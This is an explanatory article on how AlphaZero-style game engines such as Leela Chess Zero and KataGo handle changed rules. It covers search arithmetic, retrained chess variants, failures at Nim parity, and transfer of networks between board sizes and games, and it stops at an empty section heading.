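# How superhuman game-playing AI copes with small changes to the rules

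## How game engines learn, and where the rules enter

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Chess engines surpassed the best human players around the turn of the century, and Go engines did so in the 2010s. Many of the strongest engines now learn by playing millions of games against themselves under one set of rules. But people change the rules fairly often, for example by playing chess without castling (a move that shelters the king behind its pawns), or Go on a smaller board, or with a head start for the weaker player. An engine that has practised only the standard game may play the altered one nearly as well or surprisingly badly, and the result depends a good deal on which part of the engine the change affects.

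*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, the program on which most of these engines are modelled. AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without copying human games. Its best-known open-source descendants are Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which plays chess, and KataGo, which plays Go.

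### The AlphaZero design

Earlier chess programs scored a position by adding up features that human experts had chosen, such as material and king safety. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at which moves to examine. The value output is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win.

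The engine chooses its move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. If the game is over there, the engine records the actual result. Otherwise, the network evaluates the position. The engine then uses that value to update the running average for every move along the path. Each round is called a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much an engine searches. When the visits run out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

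At every step down the tree the engine has to choose which move to follow, and it does so with a formula known as PUCT. It picks the move *a* with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far behind the move, P(a) is the probability the policy output gave it (its prior), N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of those visits that went to this move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it tries this one. This selectivity makes the design efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program of the day, and did not lose a game in a match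 of 100.

Training starts from random weights. The engine plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves by search, and stores three things for each position: the position itself, the share of visits π that each move received, and the eventual result z. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value output v towards the result that actually occurred. The second pulls the policy output p towards the verdict of the search, which is normally better than the network's own first guess. The improved network guides the next round of games, whose searches are better in turn, and so on. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, with 800 visits a move, on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Silver and colleagues repeated the process separately for each game,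 so the method was common to chess, shogi and Go but the weights were not.

### Three places where the rules enter

AlphaZero started with no knowledge of strategy, but its designers gave it the rules. Most of them are in a hand-written simulator, which lists the legal moves in a position, works out the position after each one, recognises the end of a game and scores it. Changing the simulator is routine programming. To ban castling, a programmer removes it from the list of legal moves, and the search then never considers it.

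Rules also shape the format of the network's inputs and outputs. AlphaZero received a chess position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Most marked where each type of piece stood now and over the previous seven moves. A few held facts that the board doesn't show, including four grids for the remaining castling rights and one that counted moves without progress, because the rules of chess end a game in a draw after too many of them. The network's output had 4,672 slots, one for each combination of a starting square and a type of movement: 56 straight or diagonal movements, 8 knight's moves and 9 rare kinds of promotion. AlphaZero set the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest.

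A changed rule can fit this format well, badly or not at all. Chess without castling fits well, because the input grids can already describe a position in which neither player has the right to castle. A pawn that steps sideways also has a slot, since the straight movements cover every direction. But a new piece that leaps three squares forward and one to the side would have no slot, so the network could not recommend its moves, however much it searched. Changing the board size causes a similar problem. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* that many networks end in layers that tie each output to every point of a board of fixed dimensions, so they cannot run on any other board. Their own networks apply the same small filters across a board of any size, and average or otherwise pool the results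 to get the value.

Training adjusts the weights to reflect the consequences of the rules, but the weights contain no explicit rules. Under ordinary chess rules, stalemate (a position in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check) is a draw. Every self-play game that ended in stalemate therefore pushed the value output towards 0 for the positions that led there, and trained the policy output to avoid stalemate when ahead. If stalemate became a win for the player who forces it, the same position would still produce the same outputs, because the 119 grids don't record which version of the rule is in force. Only further training could change those outputs.

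Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developer corrected a flaw in its version of the Japanese Go rules. KataGo's rules page warns that networks trained before the correction may misjudge the affected positions even inside the updated program. Users therefore need both the new software and a new network. The page also says that a network trained without a ban on one rare repeating sequence should work fine with the ban for all practical purposes. How much an outdated network matters depends on how often the rule change alters which move is best.

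### An old network inside a search with new rules

When an engine has an updated simulator but old weights, its search can still discover what the network gets wrong. The PUCT formula lets us estimate how long that takes. Counting stalemate as a win is a convenient and realistic example. Shatranj, an early form of chess, had this rule, and Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, included it among nine chess variants for which they trained new engines.

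Say that the engine can force stalemate immediately, and so win under the new rule. The old network gives the stalemating move a prior of 1%. Its rival is a sensible move with a prior of 60% and a value of 0.3. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero treats a move with no visits as if its value were 0, and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, sets the constant c to 1.1. Assume for simplicity that nearly all visits go to the rival. After N visits the two scores are then roughly

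stalemating move: 0 + 1.1 × 0.01 × √N

rival: 0.3 + 1.1 × 0.60 × √N / (1 + N)

The bonus for the stalemating move rises slowly while the rival move's bonus shrinks, and after about 860 visits their scores are equal, at close to 0.32. The search doesn't try the winning move until then. With a prior of 10% instead of 1%, the scores would be equal after about 17 visits.

Once the search tries the stalemating move, the simulator scores the finished game as a win without using the network's estimate. The move's average jumps to 1, and every later visit also counts as a win. But the engine plays the most visited move, so the stalemating move must still overtake its rival's 860 visits, which brings the total to around 1,700. An engine limited to the 800 visits per move that AlphaZero used in training would never find the win. At AlphaZero's full speed in chess, 1,700 visits take about a fiftieth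 of a second.

These figures depend on details of the design. KataGo and Lc0 give an untried move a starting value slightly below that of the current position, rather than 0. With the constants in Wu's paper, the move in this example would get its first visit after roughly 300 visits, not 860. The underlying problem still seems to occur in practice. In informal tests, Wu noticed that good moves with low priors could remain undiscovered if their first evaluation came out badly, and he made KataGo give certain moves a minimum number of visits during training.

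The stalemate is much harder to find when it lies several moves ahead. Suppose the engine must first play a quiet preparatory move, again with a prior of 1%, and the old network rates every position after it as a draw. The search first tries the move after about 860 visits, as before, but the game isn't over, so the simulator returns no result and the move's average stays at 0. The bonus halves after that first try and keeps shrinking. By the same arithmetic, the second try comes at about 3,200 visits and the hundredth at about 7.5 million, which is more than a minute and a half of AlphaZero's search. If none of those hundred tries reaches the stalemate, the search never applies the new rule and relies on the old network's estimate of a draw.

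Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, argue that search would eventually make up for the network's errors if its budget were arbitrarily large, so the difficulty is doing this with the budget available. For example, an agent may face a door that was open during training and is now shut. The old value estimate behind the door remains high, and each simulated attempt to go through lowers it only slightly, so the agent can waste most of its search there. In small mazes with shifted openings, they got close to the best possible behaviour on low budgets by making the search greedier and deeper, keeping the tree from one move to the next, and cutting out loops. A maze has no opponent, and it is not clear that the same changes would work in chess.

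### The rules of Go

Much of the evidence about changed games comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, starting with Black. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate holes is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group "alive" and a group that cannot avoid capture "dead".

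In some Go positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a move that restores the position from just before the opponent's last move. Stricter versions, called superko, forbid a return to any earlier position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

The player with more points wins, and there are two main ways to count points. Area scoring, the Chinese method, counts a player's stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Territory scoring, the Japanese method, counts the surrounded points plus captured stones. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* notes that the two usually agree to within one point. Near the end of the game, however, an unnecessary defensive move inside a player's own territory loses a point under Japanese rules but not under area scoring. White also receives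 a fixed number of extra points, called komi, to offset the advantage of Black's first move. Komi in Japan has risen from nothing to 4½, then 5½, then 6½, and American rules now set it at 7½. The half point prevents most ties.

Computer Go often uses the Tromp–Taylor rules, a version of area scoring that Tromp's *The game of Go* sets out in ten sentences. Human players normally stop early and agree on which stones are dead. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, every stone still on the board after two consecutive passes counts as alive, so a dead stone that was never captured can keep the empty points around it from counting as the opponent's territory.

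### Kinds of rule change

The changes that researchers have studied fall into a few types, and each one touches the engine somewhere else.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the simulator | Effect on the network's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Chess without castling | New list of moves | Usually none, unless a move has no slot |
| Goal | Stalemate wins | New test for who has won | None |
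| Scoring | A different komi in Go | New final count | None, unless the inputs include the komi |
| Board size | Go on 13 × 13 | New grid | Fixed-size layers no longer fit |
| Starting position | Shuffled pieces in chess | New first position | Usually none |

Changes to the goal or scoring can cause the most trouble, even though they look harmless in the last column. The board looks the same, so a network that has no input for the new rule gives the same output as before. In Go, the same final position can be a win for Black at a komi of 6½ and a loss at 7½, which is why KataGo's network takes the rules as part of its input. Some changes of goal are more drastic. Soemers and colleagues included Misère Hex, which reverses the win condition of the connection game Hex, so that much of what a network has learned about good positions in Hex becomes misleading.

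A new starting position is a milder change in one respect, because the moves and the goal stay the same and whatever the network has learned about them still holds. But the game may begin in, and remain among, positions unlike any in its training. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. An opponent with a strange style can also cause it, even when the rules don't change.

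### Three ways of adapting an engine

Engineers who want an existing engine to play a changed game can update the simulator and leave the weights as they are. This is called zero-shot transfer, and the stalemate calculation above is an example. They can also continue training the old weights on the new game, which is called fine-tuning, or discard the weights and train from scratch. Training from scratch avoids carrying over anything learned from the old game, but all the training has to be repeated. That now takes much less computation than it once did. By Wu's figures, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, with about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about 74 for ELF.

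Methods that need less computation than full retraining are usually compared with a network trained on the changed game from the start. Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on one game, then had the transferred network play 300 games against a network trained on the target game. To test fine-tuning, they first trained the transferred network for another 20 hours on the target game. A win rate near 50% after fine-tuning means that the earlier training neither helped nor hurt. A rate well below 50% indicates negative transfer, meaning that the engine ended up worse than if it had started from random weights. This test slightly favors fine-tuning, because the transferred network has had 40 hours of training in total and its opponent 20.

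### What "superhuman" means

In most of this literature, "superhuman" means stronger than the best human players. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a well-known scale of AI performance whose top level, also called "superhuman", requires a system to outperform all humans. The scale rates skill in one domain separately from skill across many.

Researchers use various kinds of evidence, often indirect, to show that an engine is superhuman. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against champion programs, not people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note that KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The evidence is sometimes direct. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its claim on an agent for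 the online strategy game that came first in all ten weekly standings during its deployment and finished significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans.

For engines that search, "superhuman" describes a network at a given number of visits, not the network alone. Wang and colleagues put the KataGo network they studied at about the level of a top-100 European player when it played without search, and far above any human at 4,096 visits a move. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), doubling the visits moves one Go engine from the level of top humans to superhuman. The paper estimates the engine's Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with twice as many, on a scale where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. People disagree about whether a program is superhuman if it also loses to some very weak opponents. All of these measurements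 concern games under the rules on which the program trained.

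## Training a new engine for each rule change

Training from scratch is the most thorough way to adapt an engine to a changed game, and Tomašev and colleagues used it for their nine variants of chess. They were interested in game design because professional chess produces many draws and players memorise long openings at home. Finding out what a new rule would do used to take years of human play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, was already campaigning for chess without castling.

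### Nine variants of chess

Each variant changes one rule and keeps the board and the pieces. The team left out changes to the starting position, such as the shuffled pieces of Chess960. In two variants they had to adjust the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, because players could otherwise move pawns back and forth forever.

The researchers trained a separate network for classical chess and for each variant, with identical settings: 1 million training steps on batches of 4,096 positions, and 800 simulations per move in self-play. Each trained engine played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. An engine playing itself would repeat almost the same game, so the researchers drew the first 20 half-moves (ten by each player) at random, favouring moves that the search had visited more.

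In the table below, White's score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The last three columns give the value of each piece in pawns.

| Variant | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
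| No castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate wins | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their second or third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
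| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

Torpedo stands out for giving White a clear advantage at both speeds. Most of the other differences at one minute are a few tenths of a point, too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000 games.

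Four variants produced fewer draws than classical chess: Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate wins. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later version of the study in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the probability that each has a lower draw rate than classical chess at 99.9% or more in one-second games, but at 87% or more in one-minute games. Chess players have long argued about whether counting stalemate as a win would make the game more decisive. Stalemate wins had only 2.4% fewer draws than classical chess in one-second games and 0.8% fewer in one-minute games, which suggests that the change would hardly make high-level chess more decisive.

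The engines learned to use their new moves. In the one-minute games, a pawn made a torpedo move in 94% of Torpedo games and a backward move in 97% of Pawn-back games. Sideways steps made up 12% of all moves in Pawn-sideways. Self-captures occurred in 42% of games under that rule, and in most of these the player captured one of its own pawns. Stalemate ended 31% of the decisive games in Stalemate wins, although in some of those the winner could have given checkmate instead.

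To estimate what the pieces were worth, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the result of a game from piece counts alone:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + Σ wᵢ dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the player's surplus of one type of piece, wᵢ is the weight of that type, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives the values in the table. For classical chess, these are close to the textbook values. In Pawn-sideways, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns, mainly because the pawns are so much stronger. AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns in this variant, which would normally be a bad trade in classical chess.

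These comparisons depend on the ten engines playing about equally well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baselines for measuring the engines' strength and relied partly on Kramnik's judgement of the games. This weakens the evidence from draw rates. Draws became more common in every variant when the engines had longer to think, so better play seems to mean more draws, and an engine that had learned its variant less well would make that variant look more decisive than it is. Torpedo may be decisive because fast pawns are hard to stop, or because a million training steps teach an engine less in a game with more legal moves. The self-play results can't distinguish between these explanations.

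The team also never had the classical network play any of the variants. The closest they came was to sample openings from one network's policy output and calculate how likely another network was to choose the same moves. If the difference is spread evenly over 20 half-moves, their figures imply that the classical network gave each move in a No castling opening about half the probability that the specialised network gave it. The figure is about 88% for Stalemate wins and 36% for Pawn one square. Part of the gap comes from moves that the new rules forbid, which an updated simulator would remove. Search might make up for some of the rest, but the team didn't test this. The study is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero's training method works under many versions of chess, but it provides almost no evidence about how a network trained on one version would cope with another.

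### Retraining as a hobby project

DeepMind had far more computing power than most people who invent games, but KataGomo, a modified version of KataGo, shows that much smaller projects can use the same approach. Its developer, hzyhhzy, explains in *katagomo* (2025) that supporting a new game means rewriting KataGo's code for the board, the game history and the network's inputs, but usually not the training code. The project covers dozens of games, including Hex, Connect6, Chinese checkers and odd variants of familiar games. In one version of Go, each captured stone is worth four points, and in another, a player may not play next to the previous move. In AntiGomoku, the first player to get five in a row loses.

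The developer estimates that reaching the level of the top programs costs "probably <50 dollars" for almost all board games. hzyhhzy's *KataGomo* (2024), an older page for the project, lists how many days particular runs would take on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Connect Four took 6 days, Go on a hexagonal board 18, Hex 150, and Gomoku together with its relative Renju 1,500. If $50 paid for eight days, the Gomoku run would have cost more than $9,000, so the estimate seems to fit the smaller runs. The engine for Capture Go, in which the first player to capture a set number of stones wins, started from an official KataGo network instead of random weights, according to hzyhhzy's *Recent Releases of katagomo* (2025).

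The strength of these engines is hard to judge because many of the games have no other serious program to play against. The developer reports beating existing programs at Gomoku and Connect6. But the Reversi engine is weaker than traditional ones, and the Chinese chess engine is well behind a program called PX0. *KataGo + Daoqi = Success*, from a separate project, reports one of the few tests against a person. It describes training KataGo on a single graphics card to play Daoqi, a variant of Go. The engine could then beat the paper's author, a strong amateur ranked 6-dan by the American Go Association, even after giving a head start of four stones.

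A programming error in KataGomo shows how much conclusions about a game can depend on the quality of the engine. In ultimate tic-tac-toe, players compete on nine small boards, and each move determines which board the opponent must play on next. A user found that the network's input left out the previous move. The developer fixed this and retrained the network, which added about 100 Elo points. For the version without a tiebreak, the engine's estimate of the first player's chance of winning fell from 33% to 21%, and the estimated chance of a draw rose from 56% to 77%. The rules had not changed, but the weaker engine had made the game look more decisive. Results for the chess variants may have the same problem.

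KataGo learned almost nothing about playing the first third of Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. The developer suspects this is because Dots and Boxes is nearly an impartial game, one in which both players always have the same moves available.

### Nim and the problem of parity

Nim is the standard example of an impartial game. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style engine on Nim and found that the engine got worse at judging positions as they added heaps.

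People have known how to play Nim perfectly since 1901. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win by making every count even. For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. The winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine, which leaves zero, two, two and four.

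The correct evaluation depends on the parity of each column, that is, whether its count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis give several reasons why a neural network has trouble learning parity by self-play. In chess or Go, someone who sees only half the board can still make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, and a network can start from such rough guesses and refine them. Parity doesn't allow this, because a single hidden counter can reverse the answer, and the visible part of the position has no correlation with the correct evaluation.

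The value output also learns from noisy game results. Early in training both sides play badly, so the winner of a game has often passed through theoretically lost positions. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis had found that a modest share of wrong labels was enough to keep a network from learning parity any better than chance. When the value output is no better than chance, it gives search little guidance and the policy output learns from poor searches, so the cycle of improvement that AlphaZero relies on never properly starts.

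The tests used games with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 9, 11 or 13 counters respectively, so even the largest game has only 645,120 positions. With five heaps, the value output correctly identified the winner in about 90% of positions. This fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The policy output for seven heaps was almost indistinguishable from random play.

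More search didn't reliably help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The policy output gave 97.4% to taking eight. The engine's search visited the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and only about nine times in 4.2 million. This is the problem of a low prior from the stalemate example, but in a game on which the engine had trained. In a six-heap position with a less confident policy output, the search did find the winning move by 65,536 simulations. At the start of the seven-heap game, it failed to settle on any of the three winning moves after more than four million. (One of the three that the paper lists, taking seven from the heap of nine, is actually a losing move. The player should take three.)

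The five-heap engine nevertheless played the opening correctly, giving 97.9% to the winning first move. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position that can arise. They illustrate this with a game that has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A player who memorises the first move, taking both counters from the larger heap, will win automatically, since every later move removes exactly one counter. But to play well from any position, the player has to know whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

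Zhou and Riis ran two controls, both with five heaps, to test whether parity was the problem or something was wrong with this particular engine. First, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for every position. The tables' choice of moves was about twice as accurate as the network's, but their evaluation of who was winning was no better. Second, they changed one rule of Nim so that each heap belonged to one player. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

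In the second control, a small rule change turned a game that self-play struggles with into one that it learns almost immediately. The control is weaker as evidence about parity, because the new game is also much easier in every other respect. Neither control covers seven heaps, where the engine did worst. The training runs were also small, with 50 to 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every design and do not claim that AlphaZero-style methods can never master Nim. Their network may have made learning harder because it read the heaps in sequence, although heap order makes no difference in Nim.

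They also looked for the same weakness in chess. In a position that imitates a simple form of Nim, Lc0's policy output gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its search found the right move after a few visits. Parity seldom decides a chess game, and when it does, search can often correct the network. In *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*, Queen Mary University of London says that the findings do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

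### Can a network represent the solution?

A network with the right weights can play small games of Nim correctly, so one that fails at them after training probably fails because training didn't find those weights. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a network for a small game of Nim, with no training. A check of every position that can arise found that the network plays perfectly.

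Whether a network can play very large games of Nim perfectly depends on its type. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) studies networks with a fixed number of layers whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range. A small number of inputs is always enough to switch on a unit in these networks, however large the board is. The paper proves that they can do no more than a class of simple logic circuits known as AC⁰, which mathematicians showed in the 1980s cannot compute parity for inputs of every size. So no network of this type can play Nim perfectly on all boards. However, the proof doesn't cover the networks that people normally train, and because it concerns ever larger boards, it doesn't explain a failure at seven heaps.

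Riis also shows how to avoid the obstacle by giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, in which every binary column has an even number of 1s. The opponent reduces the 5 to a 4, which changes only the last column. The player can restore the balance by changing the same column again, for example by reducing the 3 to a 2. The player can find this move by looking at what the opponent changed, without counting the whole board.

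In a test with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, Riis trained two networks on a million examples labelled with the correct replies. The network that saw only the current position chose a correct move about 8% of the time. The one that also saw the previous position stalled at around 54% before reaching more than 99.9%. During the stall, nearly all its mistakes were in the last binary digit alone.

This was a single training run, and the network had a lot of help. Its examples always started from a balanced position, and a player who hasn't yet reached one can't use the trick to find the first winning move. It also learned from perfect answers instead of the results of its own games. Riis leaves open whether an engine could discover the method through self-play.

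## Moving a trained network to a changed game

Training from scratch discards whatever in the old weights still applies to the new game. A person who moves from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 Go keeps most of what they have learned, and a network might be able to do the same. Soemers and colleagues tested this on a wide range of board games in Ludii, a program with more than 500 games written in a common description language. They changed the board size, the board shape, the winning condition or the whole game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised such changes in 2018 as challenges for systems that learn games.

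### Fitting old weights to a new board

Fully connected layers tie a network to one board size because they have a separate weight for every pair of input and output points. Connecting one 9 × 9 grid to another takes 81 × 81 = 6,561 weights, while connecting two 19 × 19 grids takes 361 × 361 = 130,321. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter, here 3 × 3 with nine weights, at every point, so it works on a grid of any size.

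Soemers and colleagues used only convolutional layers to compute the policy output, which is a stack of grids with one number for each square and type of move. For the value output, the network first pools each grid, for example by averaging it, so later layers always receive the same number of inputs. KataGo handles different board sizes in much the same way.

The input grids can also differ between games, and weights trained on one grid are useless when attached to another. Ludii builds these grids from a game's description. Some have the same meaning in every game, such as the grid that marks the last move. For each type of piece in the new game, the transfer program looks for a piece with the same name in the old game. If there isn't one, it chooses the piece whose written rules need the fewest edits to match. It then copies the weights. A grid without a counterpart gets weights of zero,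 or random weights if more training will follow.

The policy output needs similar treatment. For games in which players only place stones, it has a single grid for ordinary moves. For games in which pieces move, it has 49, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance, with all distances of three or more squares in the same direction grouped together. When a network is transferred from a placement game to a movement game, the program copies the single grid's weights to all 49. In the opposite direction, almost nothing the network learned about choosing moves carries over.

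This matching compares what the grids record, not the rules of the game. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones, and in Misère Hex, whoever completes such a chain loses. The two games use identical grids, so all the weights transfer unchanged, and the network keeps building the chain even though completing it now loses.

### Results without further training

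The main experiment covered nine games with two to six variants each, for a total of 150 transfers, counting each direction separately. Each 20-hour training run used eight graphics processors and 80 processor cores, and both networks searched for 800 iterations per move in the test games.

Only the board size changed in 108 of these transfers, half of which went from a smaller board to a larger one. The small-board network won more than 50% of its games in 25 of those 54 cases. Networks trained on 9 × 9 or 11 × 11 Hex won every game on the 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 boards against networks trained on those boards. In the 54 transfers from a larger board to a smaller one, no transferred network reached a 50% win rate, and 12 won no games.

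Changes to the board's shape or the game's goal were much harder. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece to the far side of the board, no transfer between square and hexagonal boards scored above 2.7%. Transfer between Hex and Misère Hex on the same 11 × 11 board scored 0% in both directions. Scores were higher in Broken Line, where players try to form a diagonal line. A network trained to make lines of five scored 49.7% when it had to make six, and the reverse transfer scored 47.2%. But these networks may have drawn almost every game, since some scores in the tables are only possible if a draw counts as half a win.

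Most scores for transfer between distinct games were also close to 0%. The largest exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a 5 × 5 version of shogi, which beat the full shogi network in 97% of games. This is weak evidence of transfer because the shogi network was probably weak. Even a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece and no way to return captured pieces to the board, scored 52.7% against it.

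The successes on larger boards have a similar problem, because every network trained for the same number of hours, not the same number of games or updates. On a larger board, the network takes longer to evaluate a position, Ludii takes longer to process a move, and games tend to last longer. Soemers and colleagues therefore plotted each result against the ratio of training epochs (fixed blocks of 256 updates) that the two networks had completed. The small-board network had always completed at least as many as the large-board network. A 100% score on 19 × 19 Hex may mainly show that the network trained on that board had barely learned the game.

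Extra training can't be the whole explanation, however. A network trained on the smallest board for the line-making game Yavalath won almost no games on the largest, and a 9 × 9 Gomoku network scored only 18.7% at 19 × 19. Some boards are probably too small for a network to learn the strategies that matter on big ones. With a fixed computing budget, training on a small board can still work better than training on the target board, but the results don't show that a network loses nothing when the board grows.

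### Results after fine-tuning

The transferred networks did much better after another 20 hours of training on the target game. They scored above 75% in 31 of the 150 transfers and below 25% in only five. Many of the other scores were close to 50%, so the earlier training made little difference by then in those transfers. The table gives some of the more informative results, including a few transfers between distinct games.

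| Trained on | Moved to | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 9 × 9 | Hex 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex 19 × 19 | Hex 9 × 9 | 0% | 48.3% |
| Konane 12 × 12 | Konane 8 × 8 | 0% | 20.7% |
| Breakthrough, smallest hexagonal board | Breakthrough, 8 × 8 squares | 0% | 95.3% |
| Hex 11 × 11 | Misère Hex 11 × 11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Misère Hex 11 × 11 | Hex 11 × 11 | 0% | 45.3% |
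| Hex 19 × 19 | Misère Hex 11 × 11 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Gomoku 9 × 9 | Connect6 19 × 19 | 36.7% | 95.0% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Diagonal Hex 13 × 13 | Hex 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

A score of 0% before fine-tuning did not reliably predict the score afterwards. The 11 × 11 Hex network lost every game of Misère Hex at first, but after fine-tuning it won nearly every game against a network trained only on Misère Hex. Recognising chains of stones presumably helps in both games, even though the value of those chains is reversed. When the same transfer was made from a 19 × 19 board, the fine-tuned network did clearly worse than one trained only on Misère Hex.

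The worst cases of negative transfer came from Diagonal Hex, where cells connect only through "diagonal" links, in which an edge joins the corner of one cell to the corner of another. Even after fine-tuning, a network trained on 13 × 13 Diagonal Hex won no games of ordinary Hex on the same size of board. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting stones may differ too much. They also point out that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the old value output would have learned from very different results.

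The amount of negative transfer in less extreme cases is uncertain. The researchers repeated the transfers between distinct games with networks of equal size. Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already had the same number of weights, so their second run seems to be a plain repetition. The transfer from Diagonal Hex to Hex scored 0% both times on 13 × 13 boards, but on 11 × 11 boards it scored 6.3% the first time and 42.3% the second. A single score in these tables can therefore be far off, even though each is based on 300 games, because the variation comes from training and not from the test games.

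### Other network designs

Soemers and colleagues' grids can only represent long moves roughly, which matters in a game like chess. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, replaced the grids with a graph in which squares are points and possible moves are lines between them. The network calculates a probability for each line, so the same weights can handle the 455 possible moves of 5 × 5 chess and the 1,858 of the ordinary game. Rigaux and Kashima trained the network on the small board and then moved it to the large one.

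The network had an Elo rating of 807 with no training at 8 × 8. Fine-tuning raised this to 1,181 after a couple of rounds and eventually to 1,876. These ratings come from games between the researchers' own networks, with the average of the initial group fixed at 1,000, so they can't be compared with the ratings of human players. Rigaux and Kashima also trained each network only once. The design is useful for rule changes because the inputs mark which moves are legal, so the network would receive some information about a new movement rule even before retraining.

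Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also accept boards of different sizes. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) found that starting from weights trained on small boards sped up learning and improved play, particularly in Gomoku.

### Moving a single brick

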